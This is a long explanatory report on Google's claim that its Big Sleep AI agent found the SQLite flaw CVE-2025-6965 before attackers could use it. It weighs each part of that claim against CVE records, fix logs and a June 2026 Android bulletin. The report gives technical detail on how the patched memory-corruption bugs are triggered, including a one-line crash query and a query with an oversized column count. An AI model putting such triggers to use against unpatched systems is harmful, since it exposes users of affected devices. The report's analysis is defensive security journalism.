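# Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965: the claim that an AI agent stopped an exploit

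## What Google announced, and what Big Sleep is

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for security flaws. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software. On 15 July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, and that attackers had been about to use it. SQLite is a database engine that runs on phones and in browsers and many other programs.

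Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the case in one paragraph of *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025), a longer post about Google's security plans for that summer. Walker wrote that Big Sleep "discovered" the flaw with the help of Google's threat intelligence unit. He also wrote that the flaw was "critical" and "known only to threat actors", and that Google had predicted its imminent use and "cut it off beforehand". Walker believed that no AI agent had directly foiled such an attack before. Two days later, Sandra Joyce, who runs Google Threat Intelligence, repeated all this in nearly the same words in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a slightly more modest claim. In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Google's Big Sleep Becomes First AI Agent to Prevent CyberAttack*, he wrote that Big Sleep "helped us detect and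 foil an imminent exploit", which may mean that the agent did much less than discover the flaw itself.

Walker's paragraph contains six claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Big Sleep discovered the flaw. The public record of a flaw usually names its finder, and an account of the investigation would show what the agent had to go on and what people did.
2. The flaw was critical. On the standard severity scale this word has a numerical threshold.
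3. Only attackers knew of it. Nobody outside can prove this, but an earlier bug report from someone else would refute it.
4. Attackers were about to use it. The evidence would be their preparations, which Google says it saw.
5. Google cut them off beforehand. For this to hold, a fix has to have come before the attack. Any sign of successful use counts against it.
6. It was a first. Walker wrote "we believe", so this is a statement about what Google knew of. One earlier case would be enough to overturn it.

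Google could be right that attackers knew about the flaw and still give the agent too much credit.

### SQLite and the vocabulary of flaws

SQLite is a database engine that developers build into their programs as a library of less than a megabyte, whereas most database engines run as a separate server that other programs send requests to. It keeps a whole database in one ordinary file on disk. Its developers have placed the code in the public domain, so anyone can use it for free. SQLite's *Most Widely Deployed and Used Database Engine* lists every Android device, iPhone and Mac, every Windows 10 machine, the Firefox, Chrome and Safari browsers, and most television sets among the places it is used. SQLite's developers estimate that over a trillion SQLite databases are in use, since each of more than four billion smartphones holds hundreds of database files.

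So a flaw in SQLite is potentially a flaw in all of these products, although an attacker's chance of reaching it varies by product. After the SQLite developers fix the original code, the maker of each phone, browser or television has to ship the new version. SQLite is also unusually well tested. Before each release, its developers run automated tests that cover every branch in the program, meaning every point where it can go one way or another. The bugs these tests miss tend to occur only under an odd combination of circumstances.

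A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm, and an exploit is the code or input that does so. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because writing one can be hard. A zero-day here means a vulnerability that attackers know of before the software's maintainers do, which leaves the maintainers zero days to prepare. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic, use the term more loosely, for any flaw unknown to the maintainers, whether or not an attacker has found it. Joyce also glosses the term as "previously-unknown", but then makes the distinction that Google's claim depends on, which is that Big Sleep had already found flaws unknown to defenders, but this time attackers knew of the flaw.

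The flaw in SQLite could cause memory corruption. SQLite is written in C, a programming language that does not check whether a program stays inside the block of memory it has set aside for a piece of data. If the program writes outside that block, it overwrites adjacent memory, which may hold a number or an address that it uses later. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take control of the program. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* lists the usual outcomes, which range from a crash or a data leak to running code of the attacker's choosing.

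A CVE record is the public catalogue entry for a vulnerability. It gives a number, a short description, the affected versions, a severity rating and often a credit to the finder. Its issuer may be neither a neutral body nor the software's maintainers. The SQLite developers write no CVE records, and complain that third parties often publish them without asking. The record for this flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), lists Google as its issuer, and Google published it on the same day as Walker's post.

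The severity rating is a CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 based on a scorer's answers to set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, and how much damage it does. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are rated "critical". The answers involve judgement, and scorers disagree. Google gave this flaw 7.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, also listed a score of 9.8 under an older version of the scale.

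### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which began in mid-2023 and which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described on Project Zero's blog in June 2024. The name Naptime was a joke about the naps researchers could take while the software did their job.

Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand thought that other people were testing language models unfairly. Meta, for instance, had published a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, in which the model received the source code of a small program and had to answer at once with a string that would crash it. The model could not write out its reasoning or try anything. Human researchers don't work like that. They read some code, form a suspicion, test it, find that they were wrong about something and go back to the code. Naptime let a model do the same, with four tools:

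- a code browser, which shows the source of any function and every place that refers to it
- a Python interpreter, for exact calculations and for building complicated inputs
- a debugger, which runs the target program on an input and can pause it to inspect its memory
- a reporter, with which the model either declares success or gives up

In a typical run, the model reads part of the code and writes down a hypothesis about what might go wrong. It then builds an input meant to trigger the problem and runs the program on it in the debugger. Usually the input doesn't trigger the problem, and the model uses the output to revise the input or the hypothesis. When the program crashes, the model reports success, and separate software checks whether the crash occurred.

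That check is important to the design because a language model can write a persuasive report about a bug that does not exist, and human experts have to spend time sorting such reports. A crash that anyone can reproduce shows that something is wrong, even if the model's explanation is poor. To catch more errors, Glazunov and Brand compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it should not. They also ran the model many times from scratch. They had hoped it would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but this was very inefficient in practice.

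On Meta's buffer-overflow tests, where the task is to write past the end of a block of memory, the model GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and a perfect 1.00 with Naptime and ten attempts per problem. The extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement, since twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt reached only 0.20. On a harder set of memory-corruption tests, the best score was 0.76, but some of those problems had an easy crash the designers had not intended. With that crash removed, the best score was 0.58.

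Glazunov and Brand were cautious about these numbers. A benchmark always contains a bug and a known way to feed input to the program. In a real codebase, much of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

Big Sleep's makers dealt with this by starting from bugs that had already been fixed. Programmers who make a mistake in one place have often made a similar one elsewhere, and searching for these similar bugs is called variant analysis. Attackers do it too. In a November 2024 post for Google Project Zero, the team gave as a main motive that exploits kept appearing for variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Variant analysis also suited the models of the time, because "this was a bug, and there is probably another like it" gives a model a definite theory to test, while "find a flaw in this program" is too open-ended. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the post,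 attributed the fit to language models being good at matching patterns (Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

A later pair of bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, shows what a variant can look like. Big Sleep found the first, in which V8 stored a count in a 16-bit field. The field can't hold a number above 65,535, so a script with enough local variables made the count wrap around to a small number. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, gave that bug to their own agent as a starting point. The agent found the same mistake in a different compiler inside V8, where the trigger was code in WebAssembly, a separate language, instead of JavaScript. Because the two triggers look nothing alike, getting from the first bug to the second requires understanding what caused the first.

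Park and Yun also point out that Google has not disclosed Big Sleep's architecture. The Naptime post describes the agent's predecessor and the November 2024 post describes an early version, but how much the agent had changed by July 2025 is not public.

### The first find, in October 2024

The team chose SQLite for its first large test on real software, partly because another group's system had recently found a minor bug in it during a US government competition. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the programmer's note and the altered lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems.

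The run that succeeded used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it did not go in a straight line. The agent began with a vague suspicion about how SQLite handles the conditions in a query. Its first test failed because it relied on an extension that was missing from the researchers' copy. It then looked for a built-in feature that would serve instead, settled on one called `generate_series`, which produces a list of numbers, and got a crash. The crash came from a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. Only then did its explanation become precise, and it boiled the trigger down to one line:

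`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 as a special code for the row's own identifier. The faulty function subtracted one from the column number and used the result as a position in a small array, without allowing for the special code. A query on the row identifier therefore made it write to position −2, before the start of the array. This error is called a stack buffer underflow because the array is on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its working data. In the copy that the agent tested, a debugging check caught the bad number and halted the program. Release versions omit such checks, and there, in the team's tests, the write damaged an address that the function used on its next pass. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

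Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly varied inputs and watching for crashes. SQLite gets a lot of it, but years of fuzzing had missed this bug, even though a single line could trigger it. One reason is that the standard fuzzing set-ups either left out `generate_series` or had an older copy of the function. The team then ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on the right version for 150 CPU-hours, with both of the necessary keywords among its starting examples, and it found nothing. This is decent evidence that the bug was not trivial to find by chance, but it does not show that the agent was the better tool. AFL handles text formats like SQL badly, because most random changes produce input that the program rejects, and the team itself thought that a fuzzer made for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

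The researchers reported the bug in early October 2024, and the SQLite developers fixed it the same day. The bug had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk. Google believed this was also the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, places Big Sleep's 2024 work among the first cases of an agent planning and running the whole search, at a stage when a person still had to prepare each target or step in when the agent got stuck. It finds that by November 2026 agents, including some built on models that anyone can download, were discovering and confirming flaws in real software without human help and as accurately as an expert. The caveats of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what such systems can do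 today. They are a better guide to Big Sleep in the summer of 2025, though still a loose one, since the agent had had about eight months to improve.

The flaw that Walker announced, by contrast, was in released software. It affected every version of SQLite before 3.50.2, which came out on 28 June 2025, according to *SQLite*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2025). Until then, anyone who knew about the flaw had a very large number of possible targets, and Google claims that someone did know about it. By Google's account, the search also started from signs of a planned attack rather than from a list of code changes. A spokesperson told the news site The Record that the company had seen traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but did not know which flaw they meant to use (The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*).

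## How the flaw was found, and how it works

### From the attackers' traces to the flaw

Google's fullest account of the search is the spokesperson's two-sentence statement to The Record. The agent appears quite late in that account.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found the traces. The spokesperson called them "artifacts" of attackers "staging a zero day", which means preparing an attack, for instance by putting code on a server to launch it from. GTIG's analysts could not identify the flaw themselves, so they passed their "limited indicators" to other people at Google, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. The spokesperson said these people worked at "the zero day initiative", which probably means Project Zero. Google then reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it.

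If this is right, GTIG's analysts made the prediction that Walker described. They had concluded, before anyone ran the agent on the problem, that an attack was coming.

The agent's task was also narrower than ordinary bug-hunting, because Google needed the particular flaw that the attackers had. Fixing some other bug in SQLite would not have stopped the attack. So somebody had to match the agent's find to the traces, and Google has not explained how. If the traces included the attackers' own query, Google could have confirmed the match by running that query against SQLite before and after the fix. If they showed only that the attackers were interested in SQLite, the match was closer to a guess.

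Joyce also wrote that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to go through "two different versions of open-source source code" and spot the flaw by eye. This suggests that the agent may have compared two versions itself, but that is only an inference, because Joyce was describing the work the agent saved. It would fit the October 2024 find, when the agent started from a recent change to SQLite's code, which is in effect the difference between two versions. Google Project Zero (2024) noted that the bug it found then was only loosely related to that change, so a comparison can be a useful starting point even when the flaw is elsewhere in the code.

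Attackers and defenders often compare a program before and after a security fix, because the difference shows where the flaw was. That is the usual reason for comparing versions, but it fits less well here, because there was no fix to examine if only the attackers knew of the flaw. SQLite's developers had, however, fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-7458, in March 2023, and in their list of CVEs they describe it in the same words as the flaw Google announced. The earlier flaw would have been a natural starting point for a search for variants, but Google has published nothing that connects the two.

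### Who found it

Walker credited the agent with the discovery. The CVE record lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Both statements came from Google, so the difference is not an outsider's mistake.

Walker's sentence suggests that an agent found the flaw after receiving some clues, while the credit suggests that a researcher found it with help from a tool. The spokesperson said that GTIG gave its indicators to another team, which ran the agent. The credit doesn't quite fit that account, because the Threat Analysis Group is part of GTIG. Perhaps Stolyarov worked with the other team, or perhaps the handover was less orderly than the spokesperson's brief account suggested.

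Both wordings can be true. Bug-hunters normally credit the person who ran a search rather than the tool they used, such as a fuzzer. If Stolyarov chose SQLite as the target, wrote the agent's instructions and checked the result, and the agent located the faulty code, then Walker could honestly write that the agent discovered the flaw and Google could list Stolyarov as the finder. Joyce's remark supports this version, because Joyce thought a person would otherwise have had to locate the flaw.

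But the credit would be just as accurate if Stolyarov had mostly located the flaw himself, for example by narrowing the search to a few functions and then using Big Sleep to pin down the details or build a query that crashed the program. In that case, "discovered" would be too strong. Pichai's wording, that the agent "helped us detect" the exploit, fits either version.

On this point, the credit in the CVE record is better evidence than the blog post, because other organisations copy CVE records into their own systems and Google had no publicity motive for understating the agent's part. It is still weak evidence. Google entered "UNKNOWN" in the record's field for how the flaw was discovered, though that may only be the form's default. Google's technical advisory of 25 August 2025 doesn't help either, since it credits no one and does not mention Big Sleep or attackers. CERT-Renater, the security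 team of France's academic network, reprinted the advisory in its *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN589* (2025).

### What Google has kept to itself

Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the indicators consisted of, and it refused a request from SecurityWeek for technical details. The gaps matter to different degrees:

- The indicators are the most important. If they contained a piece of a query with thousands of columns in it, a good engineer might have found the flaw in an afternoon. If they didn't even point to SQLite, finding it was a remarkable feat.
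- Google has not named the model that Big Sleep ran on, so nobody can tell whether another agent with the same model could repeat the search.
- Joyce wrote that "speed and accuracy" made all the difference but gave no figure for either. The search could have taken an hour or two weeks.
- Nobody outside Google knows how many false leads there were. If the agent offered fifty candidate flaws and one was right, people still had most of the work to do.
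- The human share is unknown beyond the wording of the credit. It could include choosing the target, writing the instructions, discarding wrong answers and matching the flaw to the traces.

Google has a good reason for some of this secrecy, because attackers who learned which traces had exposed them would stop leaving those traces. But attackers would learn very little from the name of the model or the running time. In 2024 Google Project Zero named the model and published the code change that the run started from, along with excerpts from the agent's notes, including a failed test. Google has published none of this for the case it presents as a first.

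### A number too big for its field

The flaw itself is much better documented. It concerns aggregate queries, which combine many rows into one result, such as the sum of a column or the number of orders from each customer.

When SQLite prepares an aggregate query, it lists the different columns that the query uses. Wherever one of these columns appears in the query, SQLite stores the column's position in the list, counting from 0, so that it can look the column up later.

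SQLite works out the position as a 32-bit number, which can go above two billion, but then stores it in a 16-bit field, much as V8 did with its count. This field is signed, meaning that half of its 65,536 possible values stand for negative numbers, so it runs from −32,768 to 32,767. If a position *k* lies between 32,768 and 65,535, the field ends up holding

*k* − 65,536.

Position 32,767 is therefore safe, position 32,768 turns into −32,768, and position 65,535 turns into −1. The computer keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the number, which is called integer truncation.

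Ordinary queries come nowhere near this size. By default a table can have at most 2,000 columns, according to SQLite's page on its limits, and many database designers would say that a well-planned one never needs more than 100. But a query can use the same table several times under different names, and SQLite counts each copy's columns separately. Sixteen copies of a 2,000-column table make 32,000 columns, which still fit, but a seventeenth brings the total to 34,000, which is too many. SQLite allows up to 64 tables in one query, so a query can go well beyond that. Google's test queries refer to 65,535 columns, which takes 33 copies.

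SQLite originally had few fixed limits. Its developers added some in 2008 because nobody was testing sizes that had no defined maximum, and bugs kept turning up there. Anyone who compiles SQLite can raise the limit on columns in a single table, but only to 32,767, the largest number that fits in a signed 16-bit field. There was no limit on the total number of columns that an aggregate query could collect from several tables.

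The size of the query may also help explain why years of fuzzing missed the flaw. A query that names 65,535 columns is roughly a megabyte of text, and fuzzers mostly work with short inputs. A random change to a short query will almost never produce one with tens of thousands of different columns.

### What the negative number does

As with the October 2024 bug, a debugging check catches the bad number, but release versions of SQLite lack the check. They look up the column at the negative position, which is outside the list. Position −1 is the memory just before the list, and position −32,768 is more than 700,000 bytes before it.

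Google identified two places in the code where this does harm. One is where SQLite translates the query into instructions for its internal engine. SQLite reads a column number from the wrong piece of memory and puts it into an instruction, so the instruction may make no sense.

The other place is more worrying, because SQLite also writes to the wrong memory. It reads an address from the entry at the negative position, makes a copy of part of the query, and stores the address of the copy where it found the old one. SQLite does check that the position isn't beyond the end of the list, but a negative number passes that check. A second condition is harder to meet. In the code that Google printed, the write happens only if the memory that SQLite has just read already holds the address of the right part of the query. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so an attacker who wanted to use the write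 would have to arrange the memory to make it happen. Arranging memory in this way is a large part of writing exploits.

In a query with 65,535 columns, the last position is 65,534 because counting starts from zero, and SQLite stores it as −2. Each entry in the list takes up 24 bytes, so the entry at −2 would begin 48 bytes before the list. The address that SQLite reads is 8 bytes into the entry, and the list begins 8 bytes into its block of memory. The read should therefore land 32 bytes before the block, and Google's crash report confirms that it does.

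The report shows only the read, because AddressSanitizer stopped the program at that point. SQLite's developers also mention only a read outside an array in their entry for the flaw, but Google warned in the advisory that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code remotely. That may well be true, but the two test queries in the advisory only trigger the error.

An attacker also has to get SQLite to run the query. The developers point out that queries normally come from the program that SQLite is part of, and that few programs accept them from strangers. An outsider would usually need a second flaw, in that program, to insert a query. So the SQLite flaw would probably have been one of several steps in the attack that GTIG saw coming. Google has not named the program that the attackers meant to go through.

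The fix is short. In the version that the Linux distribution AlmaLinux uses for its SQLite package, SQLite compares the position with the column limit, which is 2,000 by default, and rejects the query with an error message if the position is higher. The developers added the same check to a second list, for aggregate functions such as sums and counts, where SQLite also stored positions in 16 bits. The AlmaLinux version also widens three related fields from 16 bits to 32.

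### From report to disclosure

If the published dates are all right, SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day before Google told them about it. SQLite's dates come from its log of code changes (2025) and its log for version 3.50 (2025), and Google's come from the advisory and the CVE record.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June, 19:02 | SQLite's developers add the fix to their main code |
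| 27 June, 19:56 | They add it to the 3.50 series, from which they make releases |
| 28 June, 14:00 | They finalise version 3.50.2, which includes the fix |
| 28 June | Google reports the flaw, by the advisory's dates |
| 30 June | SQLite's developers fix the flaw, by the advisory's dates |
| 1 July | Google reserves the number CVE-2025-6965 |
| 15 July | Google publishes the CVE record and Walker's post |
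| 25 August | Google publishes the advisory with the technical details |

Coopersmith put the two sets of dates into one message to the security mailing list in September 2025, without comment. SQLite's dates are the better evidence. The developers' software records the time of each change, and version 3.50.2 could hardly have contained a fix written two days after its release. The log for the 3.50 series shows only one change on 30 June, which corrects typos in the documentation. Google's own CVE record also links to the fix of 27 June. The most likely explanation is that someone at Google filled in the advisory using the dates of internal paperwork, or of a formal report that followed an informal one.

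Google's claim would be weaker if somebody else had told SQLite's developers about the bug first, but there is no sign of this. In SQLite's release notes (2025) for version 3.50.2, two of the nine items link to public forum posts where users had raised the problem. The item for this flaw has no link, which fits a private report, but most of the other items have no link either.

The same notes don't suggest an emergency. The fix is seventh on the list, between a correction to an unusual kind of join and a change to how SQLite locks a database. Its stated purpose is "to avoid downstream assertion faults", meaning failures of the debugging checks. Google may not have mentioned the attackers when it reported the flaw, or the developers may have kept quiet on purpose. They may also have thought the flaw minor, since they regard very few SQLite CVEs as real vulnerabilities.

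For seventeen days the fix was public, but users had no particular reason to hurry to install it. If the attackers were watching SQLite's log, they could have recognised their flaw on the first evening.

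## Does the public record support the claim?

### Was the flaw critical?

Walker called the flaw "critical", but that is wrong on the standard severity scale. Google scored it 7.2, which counts as "high", and also rated it "High" in the August advisory that Coopersmith quoted.

The answers behind the score are more informative than the number. In the record that CIRCL reproduces, Google answered that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network without tricking a user into doing anything. But it also answered that the attack was complex, would work only under certain conditions, and required some access to begin with. In an optional field that rates urgency by colour, Google chose green, which means reduced urgency. This is odd for a flaw that attackers had supposedly been about to use, though whoever filled in the form may have chosen green because the fix was already out.

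The score of 9.8 that INCIBE listed came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds its own ratings to CVE records. Walker can't have relied on it, because OpenCVE's change history shows that it first appeared on 22 July 2025, a week after his post. To reach 9.8, NVD had to assume that the attack was easy, needed no prior access and gave the attacker complete control. A copy kept by Croatia's national CERT still had 9.8 in mid-April 2026, but by September NVD had lowered the score to 7.7, and its answers to the scoring questions were close to Google's. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, gives the flaw only "medium" priority.

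SQLite's developers are even more dismissive of CVEs in general. They write that every vulnerability ever reported in SQLite requires an attacker who can either run SQL of their choosing or get a program to open a rigged database file. They say bug-hunters tend to exaggerate because they gain money or prestige from the number and severity of the CVEs they write. They also make a good argument that someone who can already run any query doesn't need a crash bug to bring a program down, because legal queries can use up all its memory and processor time.

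That argument is much weaker against memory corruption, particularly on a phone. Phones keep each app in a sandbox, which limits what the app can touch, so attackers usually have to chain several exploits together. Suppose the first exploit gives them control of a messaging app. They can now run code, but only with that app's permissions. On Android, one app can request data from another program through a content provider, and the request can include fragments of SQL. If a program with wider permissions does not check these fragments properly, the attackers can run SQL inside it. Legal SQL could let them read or change some of the program's data, or freeze it, but memory corruption might let them take it over, along with all its permissions.

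So the developers' precondition rules out most attackers, but not the ones who build chains like this. Google could also reply that a CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone has a working exploit. A flaw rated "high" that a capable attacker is about to use deserves more attention than a 9.8 that nobody is trying to exploit. If Walker meant this, his point was reasonable, though he chose the word badly.

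### Was it a first?

Walker claimed that nobody had previously "used" an AI agent "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild". "In the wild" means by real attackers, outside a test. The claim excludes the flaw that Google Project Zero announced in November 2024, because no attacker was known to have it. It also excludes the machine-learning filters that had blocked spam and malware for years, because they are not agents and do not look for flaws in software.

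There seems to be no public case from before July 2025 in which someone used an AI agent to find a flaw that attackers already knew about and got it fixed before they exploited it. That is only moderate support for this being the first such case, because anyone who had done this earlier would have had the same reasons as Google to keep quiet. But few organisations had both a large unit for tracking attackers and an agent that could find flaws in real software, so there were not many candidates.

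In Google's claim, "used" is easier to defend than "directly". A researcher who runs an agent is using it, so the CVE credit to Vlad Stolyarov does not count against the claim of a first. But Big Sleep helped to find a bug, people reported it, other people fixed it, and manufacturers then had to ship the fix. "Directly" would better describe an agent that noticed an attack on a live system and blocked it.

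There is also no first if there was no attack to foil, or if the attack went ahead anyway.

### Was there an attack to stop?

Eduard Kovacs raised the main doubts in SecurityWeek in the week of the announcement. Google had not explained how it judged that attackers might use the flaw, and Kovacs knew of no reports of attackers using any SQLite flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), listed none either, though Kovacs added that it is incomplete.

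The flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence about Google's claim, because the flaw should be absent whether Google stopped an attack before it began or misread the traces and nobody was planning one. Kovacs's point does show that the claim was surprising, since there had been little public sign that attackers were interested in SQLite.

CISA also adds its own assessment to CVE records. On the day of the announcement it marked exploitation of the flaw as "none", and in April 2026 it changed this to "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration is public. Google's test queries might explain the change. EPSS, a separate statistical model, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, so a high score is not evidence that they already have. Its estimate for this flaw was 0.04% the day after the announcement and 73% in September 2026.

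Google had reasons to withhold details beyond hiding which traces exposed the attackers. The clues may have come from a victim or another company that asked for confidentiality. Analysts may still have been watching the same group. A detailed account in July 2025 would also have helped other attackers build an exploit while most devices were still vulnerable. These are good reasons for withholding the indicators, but they weaken with time, and it is hard to see how publishing the date of the first trace would have helped anyone attack a phone.

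The credit to Stolyarov, whose unit tracks attackers, modestly supports Google's account that the search began with threat intelligence. It would fit less well if Big Sleep had found the flaw in a routine scan and Google had added the attackers to the story later. But the credit comes from Google's own record, so it isn't independent evidence.

### The Android bulletin of June 2026

Almost a year later, an Android security bulletin gave the first sign from outside the original announcement that attackers might have used the flaw. On 1 June 2026, Google warned that another vulnerability, CVE-2025-48595, "may be under limited, targeted exploitation", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026). CISA added it to the KEV catalogue the next day.

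The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-48595* (2026), describes an integer overflow (a number too big for its space) "in multiple locations" in Android 14, 15 and 16. An attacker who can already run code on the phone could use it to gain wider permissions without any action by the user. That is a middle step in an exploit chain, much like the one described above. Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026) places the flaw in the Android Framework, the system services that apps use directly. Neither account mentions SQLite.

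The connection comes from the fix, which updates Android's copy of SQLite, according to the code changes listed in OSV's *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database. On Android 15 and 16, the functions Google changed include `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn`, where CVE-2025-6965 occurs.

Google's internal bug number for the Android flaw, 430889718, also appears in work that began soon after the Big Sleep announcement. On 31 July 2025, the Google engineer Lee Shombert imported a new version of SQLite into Android's source code (Shombert, 2025, *Install sqlite 3.44.5 source files*). SQLite's developers had made that version a week earlier to bring the fix to the older series that Android uses. In August, Shombert updated a still older branch under the same bug number (Shombert, 2025, *Update sqlite to 3.32.4*).

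In Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), a developer who had sent the SQLite fix to GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, called CVE-2025-48595 the "embargoed identical twin" of CVE-2025-6965. Two different offices at Google issued the numbers, which may be why one flaw has two.

The identification is likely but not proven, because the update contains other repairs. One is in `concatFuncCore`, the code behind `concat_ws()`, a function that joins pieces of text with a separator. If the separator was longer than about two megabytes, SQLite could miscalculate the size of the result, set aside too little memory and write past the end of it. This is also an integer overflow, and the phrase "in multiple locations" could cover both flaws.

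Google lists Android 14 as affected, which is a reason to favour the Big Sleep flaw. The other flaw is in `concat_ws()`, which SQLite added in version 3.44 in November 2023, a month after Android 14 came out with an older version. The functions changed in Android 14 include `analyzeAggregate`, which deals with aggregate queries. So of the two flaws, only the Big Sleep one, which involves aggregate queries, could affect every version on Google's list. This would identify the exploited flaw if the number covered only one, but Google may have put several under one number, and attackers may have used only one of them, on newer phones.

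The fix took a long time to reach Android phones. The best account of the dates is a GrapheneOS statement that Final (2026) relayed on the social network Nostr.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | SQLite's developers fix CVE-2025-6965 |
| 15 July 2025 | Google announces that it has cut off the attack |
| 24 July 2025 | SQLite's developers release the fix for Android's older series |
| Late September 2025 | Google gives the fix to phone makers in a security preview |
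| 25 September 2025 | GrapheneOS includes it in an optional early release |
| 3 October 2025 | GrapheneOS includes it in its regular release |
| 1 June 2026 | Google lists the flaw in the public Android bulletin |

Divested counted 339 days between SQLite's fix and the public bulletin. Phone makers could have shipped the fix as soon as they received it in September, but Google's embargo kept the source code and details secret until the bulletin. GrapheneOS wrote that Google had "slipped up" by taking two months even to add the fix to the preview.

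Google reserved the number CVE-2025-48595 on 22 May 2025, five weeks before SQLite's developers fixed anything, but that is not good evidence that Google knew of the flaw in May. The release notes that GrapheneOS (2025) published that October list dozens of other Android flaws with neighbouring numbers, so Google probably reserved a block of them in advance.

### Was it cut off beforehand?

On the day Walker wrote that Google had cut off the attack, ordinary Android phones did not have the fix. SQLite's developers had not yet released it for the SQLite series that Android uses, and Divested names GrapheneOS as the first known vendor to ship it, ten weeks later. If the attackers were targeting Android phones, the fix could not have stopped them by 15 July. Google may have stopped them another way, such as by getting their servers shut down, but it has described no such step. If they were targeting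 something that updated quickly, the fix could have been enough.

The warning in the bulletin could mean several things, and they have very different consequences for the claim.

Google may have marked the flaw as exploited because of the intelligence from 2025, as an unnamed user guessed in a 4 June post archived by CIRCL (2026). "May be under limited, targeted exploitation" is Android's standard warning, and someone at Google who knew that attackers had been preparing to use the flaw might well have added it as a precaution. In that case, the warning would not show that an attack had taken place, and it would not contradict Walker's claim.

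Attackers may instead have used the flaw after SQLite's developers fixed it, on phones that had not yet received the fix. They could have learned of the flaw from the fix itself, which was public from June 2025, or from Google's test queries, which were public from August. GrapheneOS also argues that sophisticated attackers can get Google's preview patches as soon as phone makers do. In that case, the claim that Google "cut it off beforehand" would be true only for products that updated promptly. If the attackers were the ones Google had been watching, Google would at best have delayed them.

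A worse possibility for Google is that the attacks came before the fix. Google thought in July 2025 that the flaw was about to be used, but it could later have found earlier victims. The claim that the exploit was stopped "beforehand" would then be false, although finding the flaw would still have helped to protect later targets. GrapheneOS complained that the press had "misreported" the Android flaw as a zero-day. It was right that a fix had existed for months by June 2026, but that does not show when the first attack took place.

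Finally, the attackers may have used one of the other flaws that the SQLite update repaired. The warning would then be unrelated to the flaw Big Sleep found, though Android phones would still have gone without the fix for just as long.

The KEV entry does little to narrow this down. CISA added CVE-2025-48595 one day after Google's bulletin, so it was probably relying on Google's warning. CISA also marks exploitation of that flaw as "active" but has left CVE-2025-6965 at "poc" (proof of concept), which suggests that it does not consider them the same flaw.

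The first explanation requires the fewest new assumptions, because Google had already said that attackers knew of the flaw and were preparing to use it. Later attacks on unpatched phones are almost as plausible. Attacks before the fix are possible, but no public evidence points specifically to them.

Google could clear up much of this by giving the date of the earliest attack it knows of, or by confirming that there was none. In June 2026 it did not disclose who had found the Android flaw, who was using it or how, according to CyberInsider's *Android June 2026 update patches actively exploited zero day* (2026). It also has not publicly connected that flaw with Big Sleep. As of September 2026, Google's part of the record for CVE-2025-6965 had not changed since the day of Walker's post.

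## What the case can support in arguments about AI and cyberdefence

### The defenders' argument

Google used the SQLite case to make a larger point. Walker began the July 2025 post by writing that AI could "give the advantage back to security defenders", and the foiled exploit was its most striking example. Joyce supplied most of the reasoning two days later. Attackers had long been "taking shots at a massive goal", while defenders had a lot of ground to cover. AI had now made defenders astonishingly productive, and since they "own and control these systems", they could also repair what they found. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

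1. Attackers need only one opening, while defenders have to guard everything.
2. AI makes it much cheaper to search code for flaws.
3. Defenders control the systems, so they can repair the flaws they find.
4. Therefore AI gives defenders the advantage.

The first step, an old saying in computer security, is roughly true, though an attacker who wants to take over a phone usually has to exploit several flaws in a row.

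The SQLite case bears on the second step. If Google's account is right, an agent helped find a particular flaw in very well-tested code while attackers were preparing to use it. That is decent evidence that agents can be useful when time is short. It is weaker evidence about how much time and human work such a search takes, because Google has disclosed neither.

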